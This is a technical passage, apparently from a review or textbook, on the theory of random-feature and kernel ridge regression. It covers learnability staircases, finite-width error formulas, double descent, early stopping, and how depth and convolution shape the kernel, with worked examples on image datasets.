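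Modes with equal eigenvalues have equal learnability, so the modes of one degree split the learnability available from the training set equally. Each mode of degree ℓ + 1 gets almost none if n is far below d^(ℓ+1), while there is enough for all the modes up to degree ℓ if n is far above d^ℓ. Misiakiewicz and Montanari state the resulting theorem that, when d^ℓ ≪ n ≪ d^(ℓ+1), the model learns only the best polynomial approximation of degree ℓ to the target. Its error beyond the noise level is the average square of the target's higher-degree part. This holds with any sufficiently small ridge, including zero, and no other method that uses a rotation-invariant kernel can do better.

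The error therefore falls in steps as the training set grows. It drops when n passes the number of modes of some degree, then stays nearly level until n approaches the number of modes of the next degree. Near a drop, the error can temporarily rise if the noise is strong and the ridge, including the kernel's own contribution to it, is weak. Depth does not change this pattern for fully connected networks, because a deeper network with random weights still has a rotation-invariant kernel.

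With d = 100, there are 100 linear modes and 5,049 quadratic ones. For the ReLU kernel without a ridge, the equation for κ gives learnabilities of 0.97 for the linear modes and 0.15 for the quadratic ones when there are 1,000 examples. With 100,000 examples, the learnability of the quadratic modes rises to 0.99.

The cubic modes stay at exactly zero, however many examples there are, because the expansion of the ReLU kernel contains no t³ term or any higher odd power. These terms are missing because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, which makes f(x) − f(−x) linear in x for any sum f of ReLU units. No readout can therefore produce the product of three coordinates, for instance, at any width. Mei and colleagues note that shifting the point at which the units switch on removes this limitation. The constant appended to the inputs in the three-unit example provides such a shift.

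In a test with shifted ReLU units and d = 50, Mei and colleagues used a noiseless target of degree four. Its linear and quadratic parts each made up 40% of its average square, and its cubic and quartic parts 10% each. The test error stayed clearly above zero even when the width and the number of training examples were both near d³, or 125,000. According to the theorem, learning the whole target would take far more than d⁴, or 6.25 million, examples.

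That target varied along only one input direction, so anyone who knew that direction could have fitted it from a few examples. A rotation-invariant kernel weights all directions equally, so the model has to learn the quartic modes for all of them together. Networks that train their hidden layers can learn some targets of this kind much faster.

A better way of fitting the readout would not solve the problem. Mei and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of every method that predicts with a combination Σⱼ cⱼK(x, xⱼ), whatever loss function it uses. Even if the coefficients cⱼ were chosen with knowledge of the target, the predictions would capture almost none of the target's component in the modes beyond a cut-off set by n.

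### When the best fit is nearly exact

Benign overfitting explains how exact fitting can be harmless. On some tasks, exact fitting is also necessary for the best result, depending on both the target and the kernel. Simon and colleagues analyse tasks where, beyond the first few modes, the kernel eigenvalues and squared target coefficients follow the power laws λᵢ = i^(−α) and vᵢ² = i^(−β). A larger β means that more of the target lies in the leading modes. Simon and colleagues then examine the ratio of training error to test error at the best ridge value.

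Without noise, this fraction tends to zero as n grows if β ≥ α. If β < α, it tends to (α − β)²/[(α − 1)²β²], which is 0.11 for α = 2 and β = 1.5. In Bayesian terms, the boundary β = α corresponds to a random function drawn from a Gaussian process prior with covariance K, for which vᵢ² equals λᵢ on average. The best fit is nearly exact when the target is at least as concentrated in the leading modes as such a function.

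Noise makes the condition stricter. Simon and colleagues measure it relative to the test error that the interpolating model would have on noiseless data. The best training error still tends to zero if this relative noise is at most

(β − α)/[α(α − 1)].

For α = 2 and β = 3, the limit is one half. When the noise is below the limit, fitting the data less closely raises the test error. With α = 2, for example, keeping the training error at a quarter of the test error raises the test error by at least 6% when n is large. If the noise is strictly below the limit, a slightly negative ridge would reduce the test error further, because the ridge supplied by the kernel is already larger than is optimal for the task.

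Research on benign overfitting usually keeps the noise level s² fixed while n grows. The error from the unlearned part of the target then shrinks until almost only noise remains, so fitting the training data exactly can at best do no harm. Simon and colleagues argue that this limit misrepresents tasks with little noise, so they let s² shrink along with the unlearned part of the target. Which description is appropriate depends on how noisy real tasks are, and they examined this on images.

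They used three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). To find α, they computed 1/Tr(K⁻¹) from the kernel matrices of training sets of increasing size n. This quantity approximates κ when there is no ridge, and κ falls as n^(−α), so the slope on a log-log plot gives α. To find β, they measured how fast the interpolating model's test error fell as n grew, since without noise it should fall as n^(−(β−1)).

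A more direct method is to compute the eigenvalues of one large kernel matrix and fit a power law to them, but only the first few are accurate. Simon and colleagues compared the two methods on 2,000 artificial examples with α = 1.1 and β = 1.3. The direct method estimated α as 0.90, wrongly putting it below 1, and β as 1.37, while their own method estimated 1.13 and 1.30.

On all three image collections, the test error was lowest when the training error was close to zero. The power laws fitted the measurements well without a noise term, which suggests that the original labels contain very little noise. As the theory predicts, when the researchers added random noise to the labels, the test error was lowest at a training error that was no longer close to zero. The two exponents and the noise level also predicted how the test error changed as the ridge increased. This comparison tests only the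 shape of the predicted curves, because the researchers scaled each one to match the measured error at zero ridge.

These experiments used the neural tangent kernel of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, rather than the kernel of a network with frozen hidden layers. The error formula applies to any kernel, but the exponents depend on both the kernel and the images, so the finding that nearly exact fits are best may not hold for every random-feature model on the same images.

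### Inputs with unequal directions

The staircase assumes that all input directions are alike, but in images and many other signals a few directions account for much of the variation. In *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, Wortsman and Loureiro (2025) study Gaussian inputs in which the variance of coordinate j is proportional to j^(−p) and the variances sum to 1. At p = 0 all coordinates have equal variance, and a larger p concentrates the variance in the first few.

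They find that the kernel inherits this structure. With equal variances, its eigenvalues form separate groups, one for each polynomial degree, and the gaps between the groups produce the steps of the staircase. For any p above 0, only a finite number of gaps remain, and above p = 1/2 the eigenvalues form a continuous range. For kernels of the form (x · x′)^D with p > 1, the eigenvalues fall as a power law with the same exponent p as the data, up to logarithmic factors. Power-law inputs are thus one possible source of the power laws that Simon and colleagues measured, though they regard the pattern's origin in natural data as an open problem.

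For p between 0 and 1, unequal variances reduce the number of examples needed for some targets but not others, depending on which coordinates the target uses. The first coordinate has a variance of order d^(−(1−p)), and the last has a variance of order 1/d. A quadratic function of a single coordinate has an eigenvalue of the order of that coordinate's variance squared, and the model learns the function once n is well above the inverse of the eigenvalue. For the first coordinate, this takes slightly more than d^(2(1−p)) examples, so p = 1/2 reduces the scale from d² to d. For the last coordinate, it takes slightly more than d² examples whatever the value of p.

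Wortsman and Loureiro also simulated both cases with d = 100, using targets that combined linear, quadratic and cubic functions of one coordinate. When the target depended on the first coordinate, the error approached zero for p = 0.9, but with equal variances it levelled off well above zero over the same range of n. When the target depended on the last coordinate, the error levelled off at the same value for every p. The error theorem and the simulations use a kernel whose eigenmodes are known exactly by construction, so they do not give precise figures for a ReLU network.

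For a given p, the two simulations had the same inputs and kernel, and only the target differed. The particular draw of weights cannot explain why the model learned one target and not the other, because at infinite width practically every draw from a given distribution gives the same K. The distribution matters because it determines the eigenvalues. On Rahimi and Recht's forest-cover task, randomly placed grids did far better than random sinusoids. A random layer supports good predictions when most of the target lies in the modes with large kernel eigenvalues.

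## How test error falls with width and where it levels off

The error formula for the kernel limit contains n but not N, because it describes an infinitely wide layer. A real network has N random features, and its readout can only produce combinations of them, so the width restricts what the network can represent. Adding units helps only while this restriction is tighter than the one the training set places on what the network can learn.

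### The larger of two errors

Mei and colleagues proved how the two restrictions combine in high dimensions. Their inputs are uniform on a sphere, or have coordinates that are all +1 or −1, and the hidden weights come from the same distribution as the inputs. Suppose that n lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), that N lies well between d^k and d^(k+1), and that N and n differ by at least a small power of d. Two errors then matter:

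- The data-limited error is the average square of the target's part above degree ℓ.
- The width-limited error is the average square of its part above degree k.

The network's test error above the noise level is the larger of the two. This holds with no ridge and with any ridge δ that stays bounded as d grows.

While the number of units N is much smaller than the number of training examples n, adding units can lower the test error. Once N is at least n^(1+ε), for any fixed ε above 0, the error equals that of the kernel limit and levels off. Widening the network further neither lowers nor raises the error noticeably, even though the network then has many more weights than examples.

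Width and data play matching roles because the feature σ(w · x) depends on w and x in the same way. Each row of the feature matrix Φ corresponds to a random input and each column to a random set of weights. Approximating a function with N random units is mathematically much the same problem as estimating it from n random inputs. Simon and colleagues describe the fit as two projections, first onto the N-dimensional space of functions the units can produce and then onto an n-dimensional space determined by the training set. The smaller dimension determines how much of the target function remains after both projections.

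For example, suppose d = 100, n = 100,000, and the network uses shifted ReLUs, which can learn cubic functions. The target has no noise and has variance 1, of which 50% is linear, 30% quadratic and 20% cubic. Since n is d^2.5, there are enough examples to learn the linear and quadratic parts. A network with 1,000 units, or d^1.5, can represent only the linear part, so its error is about 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A network with 10 million units, or d^3.5, is wide enough to represent the cubic part too, but there are too few examples to learn it, so the error is about 0.2 and stays there at any greater width. Only more data can reduce the error further, and learning the cubic part would take well over d³, or a million, examples.

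These figures are asymptotic approximations, which treat 100 as very large and each degree as either fully learned or not learned at all. Under this approximation, the error falls in steps as width grows, just as it does with n, so a width well above d² already gives an error of 0.2 even if it is below n. The condition N ≥ n^(1+ε) is safer because it does not depend on where the steps lie.

Mei and colleagues also measured the error over a grid of widths and training-set sizes, using the same degree-four target in 50 dimensions. The error was symmetric in N and n, as the theorem predicts, with a high ridge along the line N = n. The theorem does not cover that line, and its error terms are small only relative to the variance of the target and the noise, so describing the peak or the last stage of the approach to the plateau takes a more precise formula.

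### Equations for finite width

At infinite width, one number κ determined the learnability of every mode. Simon and colleagues need two numbers at finite width. The first is still the threshold κ in Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ). The second, written μ here, links the threshold to the ridge. They solve

n = Σᵢ Lᵢ + δ/μ and N = Σᵢ Lᵢ + Nμ/κ.

As N grows, μ approaches κ by the second equation, and the first becomes the equation for the kernel limit. Because δ/μ and Nμ/κ cannot be negative, the total learnability is at most the smaller of n and N.

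Let z = Σᵢ Lᵢ and q = Σᵢ Lᵢ². After using the second equation to eliminate μ, the expected test error is

E = [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)(1 − rLᵢ)vᵢ² + s²] / [1 − (q(N − 2z) + z²)/(n(N − q))], with r = (N − z)/(N − q).

Simon and colleagues derived this formula without full rigour, using the same Gaussian approximation as for the kernel-limit formula. A theorem by Defilippis and colleagues (2024), restated by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, supports it by giving the same formula in different notation. The theorem requires a positive ridge that is not too small and eigenmodes whose values are suitably concentrated. Under these conditions, the formula's relative error shrinks roughly as 1/√n + 1/√N. Because this guarantee is relative, it remains informative when the test error is close to zero.

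The formula becomes much simpler without a ridge. If δ = 0 and N > n, the first equation gives z = n. This fixes κ and all the learnabilities at their infinite-width values. Substituting z = n, the denominator of E becomes

(N − n)(n − q) / [n(N − q)].

In the numerator, r is now (N − n)/(N − q), and 1 − r is (n − q)/(N − q). Each mode's factor splits as

(1 − Lᵢ)(1 − rLᵢ) = r(1 − Lᵢ)² + (1 − r)(1 − Lᵢ).

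Dividing by the denominator turns r into n/(n − q) and 1 − r into n/(N − n). The noise term s² is multiplied by n(N − q)/[(N − n)(n − q)], which is the sum of the same two fractions. Collecting the terms gives

E(N) = E(∞) + [n/(N − n)] · [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)vᵢ² + s²],

where E(∞) = [n/(n − q)] · [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + s²] is the error of the kernel limit found earlier.

If N < n, letting the ridge shrink to zero gives z = N instead. The error is then

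E(N) = [n/(n − N)] · [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)vᵢ² + s²],

with learnabilities that add up to N. Widening the network now has two opposite effects, since it raises the learnabilities but also raises the factor in front.

### The peak and the approach to the plateau

Both expressions grow without limit as N approaches n, unless the bracket is zero. As an unpenalised network gets wider, its error can therefore fall, rise to a peak at N = n, and fall again, a pattern called double descent.

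The peak in test error comes from the readout. With fewer units than examples, the readout cannot fit every example, so it averages over conflicting ones. With as many units as examples, generally only one readout fits them all, and it often needs enormous weights because some combinations of the features are almost zero on all the training inputs. Those weights make predictions on other inputs vary wildly. With more units, many readouts fit every example, and training can find one with small weights. Noise makes the peak worse, but the peak appears even with noiseless data because the unlearned part of the target acts as noise.

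The table below applies the equations to the example with d = 100 and n = 100,000, using plain ReLU units, no noise and no ridge penalty.

| Width N | Units per example | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| 100,000 | 1 | no finite value |
| 200,000 | 2 | 0.41 |
| 1,100,000 | 11 | 0.23 |
| 10,100,000 | 101 | 0.21 |
| Infinite | – | 0.21 |

The asymptotic reading of 0.5 and 0.2 is close at both ends but misses a good deal in between. A network with 200,000 units has a higher test error than one with 20,000, even though the larger network is past the peak.

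Beyond the peak, the excess over the kernel limit is n/(N − n) times the bracket. It equals the whole bracket at N = 2n, a tenth of it at N = 11n and a hundredth at N = 101n. For fixed n, the excess shrinks as 1/N when N is large. If the ratio of units to examples is fixed instead, the excess stays the same fraction of the bracket however large N and n become, so the theorem requires N to exceed n by a growing factor. In practice, a ratio of 10 or 20 may bring the error close enough to the kernel limit.

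Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, also found that the gap between the test error and its plateau shrinks as 1/N for linear targets, with N, n and d growing in fixed proportions. They found that the plateau, which is the error of the kernel limit, falls as (n/d)⁻² without noise when n/d is large. With noise, the part of the plateau above the noise level falls only as (n/d)⁻¹.

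A classical way to bound test error is to find the largest gap between training and test error over all readouts up to a certain size. Yang and colleagues calculated this gap exactly, allowing readouts slightly larger than the interpolating one. With noisy data, the true error falls but the gap grows as the square root of n/d, because fitting the noise requires larger and larger readouts and the bound has to cover the worst readout of that size. As width increases, however, the bound approaches its limit at the same 1/N rate as the true error.

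The peak also appears with features and data outside the polynomial setting. Liao, Couillet and Mahoney, in *A random matrix analysis of random Fourier features*, studied random sinusoids. Each random weight vector supplies a sine and a cosine, so N vectors give 2N features and the peak occurs at N = n/2. Their proof makes few assumptions about how the data are distributed. In ridge regression on 1,000 images of handwritten threes and sevens, with 250 to 2,000 random vectors, their formula for the training error matched the measurements, whereas the infinite-width kernel gave noticeably different values.

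### When wider is always better

A suitable ridge removes the peak. Simon and colleagues prove from the error formula that adding features never raises the test error if the ridge is optimal at each width, so no finite width does better than the kernel limit with its own best ridge. Adding features strictly lowers the error whenever the kernel can learn some part of the target.

This example shows how much the test error depends on the ridge. Let the eigenvalues be λᵢ = i⁻², let the target have vᵢ² = λᵢ, and let n = 100. The finite-width equations give the test errors below, which include the noise in the new target.

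| Width N | No noise, no ridge | Noise s² = 1, no ridge | Noise s² = 1, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.22 | 1.35 | 1.287 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 1.190 |
| 100 | no finite value | no finite value | 1.177 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 3.04 | 1.170 |
| 1,100 | 0.027 | 2.12 | 1.165 |
| Infinite | 0.024 | 2.01 | 1.164 |

Without noise, the infinitely wide network has the lowest test error, even with no ridge penalty. With strong noise and no ridge penalty, a width of 12 units gives the lowest error. A layer this narrow cannot fit 100 noisy targets, so it averages out much of the noise and acts as a crude substitute for a penalty, while an infinitely wide layer reproduces all the noise at the training points. When each width uses its best ridge penalty, the error instead falls steadily as width increases, from 1.287 to 1.164. Most of that decrease occurs by N = 50, half the number of training examples.

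An experiment that finds an optimal finite width therefore doesn't show that width is harmful, because the experimenter may have kept the ridge penalty at zero or used the same penalty for all widths.

Networks with several random layers can have a best finite width for a related reason. Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan (2022), in *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression*, analysed networks without a nonlinear activation, so that each frozen layer only multiplies its input by a random matrix. The target is linear with variance 1. The prediction is a single random draw from the Bayesian posterior over readouts that fit the data exactly, and its error includes the spread of that posterior. For n < d and wide layers, the error differs from its infinite-width value by about

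[(1 − n/d)(1 − τ²) + s²] · Σ n/N_l,

where τ² is the variance that the prior assigns to the network's outputs, N_l is the width of layer l, and the sum runs over the frozen layers.

The difference is negative if τ² is large enough, meaning that outputs drawn from the prior are typically much larger than the target's. Random layers of finite width then give a lower error than infinitely wide ones. With one frozen layer, no noise, n = d/2 and τ² = 4, the exact formula of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues gives an error of 2.5 at infinite width and a minimum of 2.0 at N = 2n. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1, so finite width only partly offsets the harm from a bad prior. With τ² at or below 1, the leading correction is never negative.

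The same analysis shows that if the narrowest layer has fewer units than the input has coordinates, the error diverges when that layer's width equals n, even without noise. The layer's position makes no difference, and widening the other layers does not remove the peak. The analysis uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but its predictions agreed well with simulations in 100 dimensions.

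### How many features are enough

According to Mei and colleagues, Rudi and Rosasco (2017) proved that the test error exceeds the noise by only order 1/√n when the number of features is proportional to √n log n. For n = 100,000, √n log n is about 3,600. In the example with d = 100, plain ReLU units and no ridge, the equations give an error of 0.35 at that width, compared with 0.21 in the kernel limit. Both results are correct, but they rest on different assumptions and concern different questions.

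Rudi and Rosasco assume that the target has a finite norm under the kernel, so a readout of limited size can produce it. They keep the dimension fixed and ask how fast the error falls as n grows, up to a constant factor. Mei and colleagues let the dimension grow with n and ask what the error itself is for one given target, which may not have a finite norm.

The finite-norm assumption is demanding in high dimensions. In the example, a readout that produces the linear and quadratic parts needs a squared norm of about 19,300, nearly all of it for the quadratic part. The bound is proportional to this number divided by √n, which is about 61 at n = 100,000, before any constant. The target's variance is 1, so the bound gives no information at this sample size. It becomes useful only with far more data, when the quadratic modes are no longer hard to learn.

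Noise and the ridge explain the rest of the disagreement. When there is noise, it is better to learn fewer modes than the data allow. A substantial ridge keeps the number of learned modes well below n, so the layer needs only enough units to represent those modes. Without a ridge, the excess error includes the term s²n/(N − n), which is small only when N is much larger than n.

The power-law results of Defilippis and colleagues, as Wu and colleagues restate them, connect the two cases. The eigenvalues fall as i^(−α), the squared target coefficients as i^(−(1+2αρ)), and the noise level stays fixed. A larger ρ means an easier target, and the target has a finite norm when ρ exceeds 1/2. With the best ridge and enough units, the error beyond the noise falls as n to the power

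−2α min(ρ, 1)/[1 + 2α min(ρ, 1)].

Reaching this rate takes a width of at least n to the power

1 − 2α min(ρ, ½)/[1 + 2α min(ρ, 1)].

The table evaluates both exponents for α = 2. Its last column ignores constant factors.

| ρ | Target coefficients vᵢ² | Error beyond noise | Width needed | Width for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | i^(−1.2) | n^(−0.17) | n^0.83 | 100,000 |
| 0.25 | i^(−2) | n^(−0.50) | n^0.50 | 1,000 |
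| 0.5 | i^(−3) | n^(−0.67) | n^0.33 | 100 |
| 1 | i^(−5) | n^(−0.80) | n^0.60 | 4,000 |

For ρ up to 1/2, the required width grows at the same rate as the number of modes the model can learn with the best ridge. At ρ = 1/2, letting α approach 1 gives a width of √n and an error of 1/√n, which match Rudi and Rosasco's figures except for the logarithm. As ρ approaches 0, the target spreads over so many modes that the required width approaches n. This is close to what happens in high dimensions, where much of the target lies in modes the model has not yet learned.

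The required width rises again between ρ = 1/2 and ρ = 1, so an easier target does not always need a smaller network. The best error in this range is so low that the random fluctuations of a narrow layer would dominate it.

These thresholds concern rates, so a network that meets them can still have measurably higher error than the kernel limit. In the earlier table with n = 100, α = 2 and ρ = 0.25, so the threshold is about √n, or 10 units. With the best ridge, 12 units give an error of 0.29 above the noise, compared with 0.16 at infinite width. Twelve units are enough for the right rate, but closing the remaining gap takes several times as many.

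### Stopping early

Stopping gradient descent before it converges also limits how many modes the readout learns, much as a ridge does. Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, calculated the test error throughout training for eigenvalues that fall as i^(−α). Their gradient descent includes random noise at every step, with variance proportional to a temperature T. The targets are noiseless.

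Modes with large eigenvalues are the first to approach their final values. The error from modes not yet learned falls roughly as (nt)^(−(α−1)/α), where t is the training time, so more data has the same effect on this term as longer training. Meanwhile the random steps accumulate in the readout and add an error that grows as t^(1/α). The best time to stop is where the sum of the two is smallest:

t* = (α − 1)/(2αT).

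The stopping time t* does not depend on the number of examples or features. At t*, the error falls as (n/T)^(−(α−1)/α), apart from a correction for finite N. For α = 1.5 the exponent is −1/3, so doubling the training set reduces the error by about 21%. Simulations with 100 examples and 100 features agreed with the predicted stopping time. Adding a ridge penalty limited how much the error grew after t* but hardly changed its minimum.

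The formula of Defilippis and colleagues also gives the exponent (α − 1)/α for a target with vᵢ² proportional to λᵢ and the best ridge. Early stopping and a ridge therefore give the same scaling with n, although the noise enters in different places.

The finite-N correction lowers the error by an amount proportional to N^(−(α−1)), which is larger for narrower networks. Kramp and colleagues build the target from the same N features that the model uses, so reducing N removes the hardest modes from the task as well as from the model. The correction therefore does not predict what happens when a network gets narrower while its task stays the same.

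### Learning from another model's labels

If only more data lowers the error floor, one way to get more is to have a trained model label new inputs. Wu and colleagues analysed this approach with two random-feature models, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns from n examples with noisy versions of the true labels. The student then learns only from new inputs labelled by the teacher. The student is sometimes more accurate than the teacher, which AI researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation.

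In the power-law setting, whether the student's error can fall at a faster rate than the teacher's depends on how well the teacher was tuned. For α = 2 and ρ = 1/2, a teacher with more units than examples and almost no ridge fits the noise in its labels, and its error beyond the noise level does not shrink as n grows. A student's error falls as n^(−2/3) if it has a suitable ridge, about as many fresh inputs as the teacher had examples, and a width of at least n^(1/3), so it can be far narrower than the teacher. The student does better because it learns fewer modes, and most of the noise that the teacher fitted is in the modes that the student does not learn.

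Wu and colleagues prove that the student can always improve the rate if noise dominates the teacher's error and the teacher is not already optimal. In some cases the student can also improve it when the unlearned part of the target dominates. If the teacher has the best ridge and enough units, the student cannot improve the rate. The best exponent is the same for both models and applies to n, the number of true labels, so adding machine-labelled inputs or widening the student does not change it.

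## What random networks achieve on images as width, depth and convolution vary

On real images, the test error of a random-feature model follows the curve that the error formula predicts as width grows. The error level at which the curve flattens depends on the kernel, and therefore on how the frozen layers are built.

### Widening one random layer

Simon and colleagues varied width from 10 to 10,000 random ReLU units on their two-class CIFAR-10 task, with 256 training images and ridge penalties from 0.001 to 100. At the best penalty for each width, test error fell steadily as the network widened. They ran 45 trials per setting and kept the training images fixed within each trial, so changes in the images could not hide the effect of width.

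Without a ridge penalty, test error changes differently with width. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) fitted random sinusoids to 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST by least squares, choosing the smallest-norm readout when several fitted equally well. As the number of features grew, test error fell, rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability, and then fell below its earlier minimum. The infinite-width kernel did better than every finite width.

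Belkin and colleagues attribute the second fall in error to smaller readouts. In a one-dimensional example with ten training points, the readout norm ‖a‖ fell from about 695 with 40 random ReLU units to about 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve became smoother. *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) tests this explanation with random ReLU features on 3,000 MNIST images. It uses the interpolating readout closest to a random point at distance R from zero. When R = 0, this is the smallest interpolating readout, and the error falls again after the peak. As R grows, the wide networks do progressively worse. Extra width therefore helps an unpenalised network only if training also favours small readouts.

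The plateau can begin well before N reaches n if training stops early. *Random feature approximation for general spectral methods* (2025) applies gradient descent to random features of the neural tangent kernel, with 5,000 training examples, on datasets including SUSY, a particle-physics classification task with d = 14 input variables. For a fixed number of training steps, adding features no longer reduced the test error beyond a threshold of order √n · d, about 1,000 for SUSY. Early stopping limits the learned modes much as a ridge penalty does, so fewer units are enough.

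Training accuracy is a poor guide to the plateau. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) shows that enough random features let a linear readout separate the training classes of Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. In the paper's theory, the required width depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, which is around ten per class in both datasets, even though the images have 784 and 3,072 input values. This explains why a moderately wide layer can fit the training images, but not how well it classifies new ones.

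### An eightfold increase in width on CIFAR-10

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) includes much larger networks. It tested about 30 existing kinds of classifier on about 2,000 new images, collected by the procedure that had produced CIFAR-10. Four of the classifiers were one-layer convolutional networks with frozen filters, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Two of the four also trained on mirror images.

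| Filters | Mirror images | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | No | 83.3% | 67.9% |
| 256,000 | No | 84.2% | 69.9% |
| 32,000 | Yes | 85.0% | 71.9% |
| 256,000 | Yes | 85.6% | 73.1% |

Using eight times as many filters raised accuracy on the original test set by 0.9 points without mirror images and 0.6 points with them. Adding mirror images at the smaller width raised it by 1.7 points. This is expected near a plateau, where extra data helps more than extra units, although mirror images also add the information that left and right rarely matter. The 95% confidence interval for each score is about ±0.7 points, so the gain from width is small even compared with the uncertainty.

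All four networks lost 12 to 16 points on the new images. A fully trained AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, scored 82.0% on the original test set and lost 13 points, so the networks with frozen filters did not lose unusually many points for their accuracy.

Recht and colleagues cut these filters from images as randomly chosen patches of 6 × 6 pixels, so the weights are not purely random. Although they did not use the labels to choose the patches, the patches contain the edges and colour contrasts that are common in photographs. The resulting kernel is therefore adapted to the inputs, though not to the task.

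### Stacking random layers

In a deep random network, each layer changes the similarity between two inputs and passes the result to the next layer. Take two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ. After one very wide ReLU layer, the inner product of their features is K(x, x′). Dividing by 1/2, its value for identical inputs, gives the cosine of the new angle:

cos θ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π.

The second layer depends on the first layer's outputs only through their lengths and the angle between them, so the same formula applies again with θ′ in place of θ. Repeating this step gives the NNGP kernel at any depth. The table shows the similarity, scaled to equal 1 for identical inputs.

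| Starting angle | 1 layer | 2 layers | 5 layers | 10 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 90° | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 120° | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

ReLU outputs are never negative, so any two feature vectors share a positive component, which grows with every layer. For large L, the angle between the vectors after L layers is roughly 3π/L radians, whatever the angle between the inputs. The entries of the kernel matrix are then almost equal, so the readout needs large weights to tell inputs apart. A ridge penalty that suited a shallow network may therefore shrink the predictions to little more than the average target.

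Other activations cause the opposite problem. A sign unit outputs +1 or −1, and a wide layer of them gives cos θ′ = 1 − 2θ/π. Two inputs with cosine similarity 0.99 have similarity 0.91 after one layer, 0.23 after five and 0.02 after ten. With depth, the kernel matrix approaches the identity, so each training example carries almost no information about any other input. The network can still fit the training data exactly, but it predicts values close to zero away from the training points.

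The scale of the weights determines which of these problems a smooth activation has. The tanh function is almost linear near zero and flattens at +1 and −1. Large weights make tanh units behave like sign units, so inputs look unrelated, while small weights shrink the signal at every layer. If each unit also adds a random constant, that constant soon outweighs the shrinking signal, and all inputs look alike because the constant is the same for each of them.

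A ReLU layer without such constants is less sensitive to the variance of its weights. If the weights have variance v divided by the number of inputs to the layer, each layer multiplies the mean squared signal by v/2. With v = 1, twenty layers shrink it about a millionfold, while v = 2 keeps it steady. The resulting kernels differ only by a constant factor, so scaling the ridge penalty by the same factor would undo the effect.

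Researchers can also set the scale from the data. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) feeds centred CIFAR-10 images to random networks with four layers of 1,024 units, using one constant per layer to keep the mean square of the weighted sums at 1. This controls the size of the signal but not the drift in angle. Some of the networks also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the average over a layer's units before rescaling. In a wide ReLU layer, that subtraction removes the shared positive component, so perpendicular inputs stay perpendicular. However, similarities between 0 and 1 then shrink from layer to layer, so a deep enough network makes inputs look unrelated.

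### Why depth adds little without convolution

Even a well-scaled stack of fully connected layers gains little from depth when the input dimension is high. Let t be the cosine of the angle between two inputs. With the same scaling as in the table, the ReLU kernels expand to

one layer: 0.32 + 0.50t + 0.16t² + 0t³ + …

two layers: 0.49 + 0.30t + 0.14t² + 0.03t³ + …

The second layer adds the cubic term that a single layer of unshifted ReLUs lacks. But the kernel still depends only on the angle between inputs, so learning cubic functions takes well over d³ examples.

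When n lies well between d and d², both networks learn only the linear part of the target, by the staircase theorem that Misiakiewicz and Montanari state. The networks differ in the ridge penalty that their kernels supply through the terms above the linear one. The coefficients of these terms add up to 0.18 for one layer and 0.20 for two, which is 0.36 and 0.68 times the linear coefficient. The second layer therefore acts like a larger ridge penalty, which could also be applied directly to a shallow network.

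The exact distribution of the weights also seems to matter little. In *One-Bit Quantization for Random Features Models* (2025), networks with one to five random layers of 512 ReLU units learned MNIST from 20 images per class. Weights of +1 or −1 gave nearly the same test accuracy as Gaussian weights. With either kind of weight, a weighted sum over hundreds of inputs is close to Gaussian, so the two kinds of layer have nearly the same kernel.

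### Convolution and pooling

Convolution changes the kernel far more than depth does, because each random filter then sees only small patches of the image. Pooling averages the filter's responses over positions. Let x_p be the patch at position p, out of P positions. If the network averages each filter's response over the whole image, its kernel for infinitely many filters is

K_pool(x, x′) = (1/P²) Σ_p Σ_q K(x_p, x′_q),

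where K is the kernel of an ordinary random layer applied to patches. If the readout instead has a separate weight for every position, the kernel compares only patches in the same place:

K_conv(x, x′) = (1/P) Σ_p K(x_p, x′_p).

Both kernels are local, because they combine only nearby pixels. Pooling adds tolerance to shifts, because K_pool still matches an object's patches when the object moves to a new position. Both properties come from the architecture and require no training.

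Convolution with pooling can greatly reduce the number of coefficients the readout has to learn. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 coordinates and about 4.7 million independent quadratic functions, while a 5 × 5 colour patch has 75 coordinates and about 2,850. With pooling over the whole image, the readout needs only one coefficient for each patch function, because all positions share it. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are far too few to learn 4.7 million coefficients but plenty to learn 2,850. These counts are only a rough guide, since the pixels of real images do not vary equally in all directions. The drawback of sharing is that a single pooled layer cannot represent how distant parts of an image relate to each other.

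Random filters do not look like the edge detectors that training produces, so it may seem odd that they work. Saxe and colleagues offered an explanation in 2011. Consider a unit that squares a filter's responses and adds them up over all positions. An image is a sum of waves, and convolution multiplies the wave at frequency k, of strength X_k, by the filter's own strength F_k at that frequency. If the image wraps around at its edges, the pooled output is proportional to

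Σ_k |F_k|² |X_k|².

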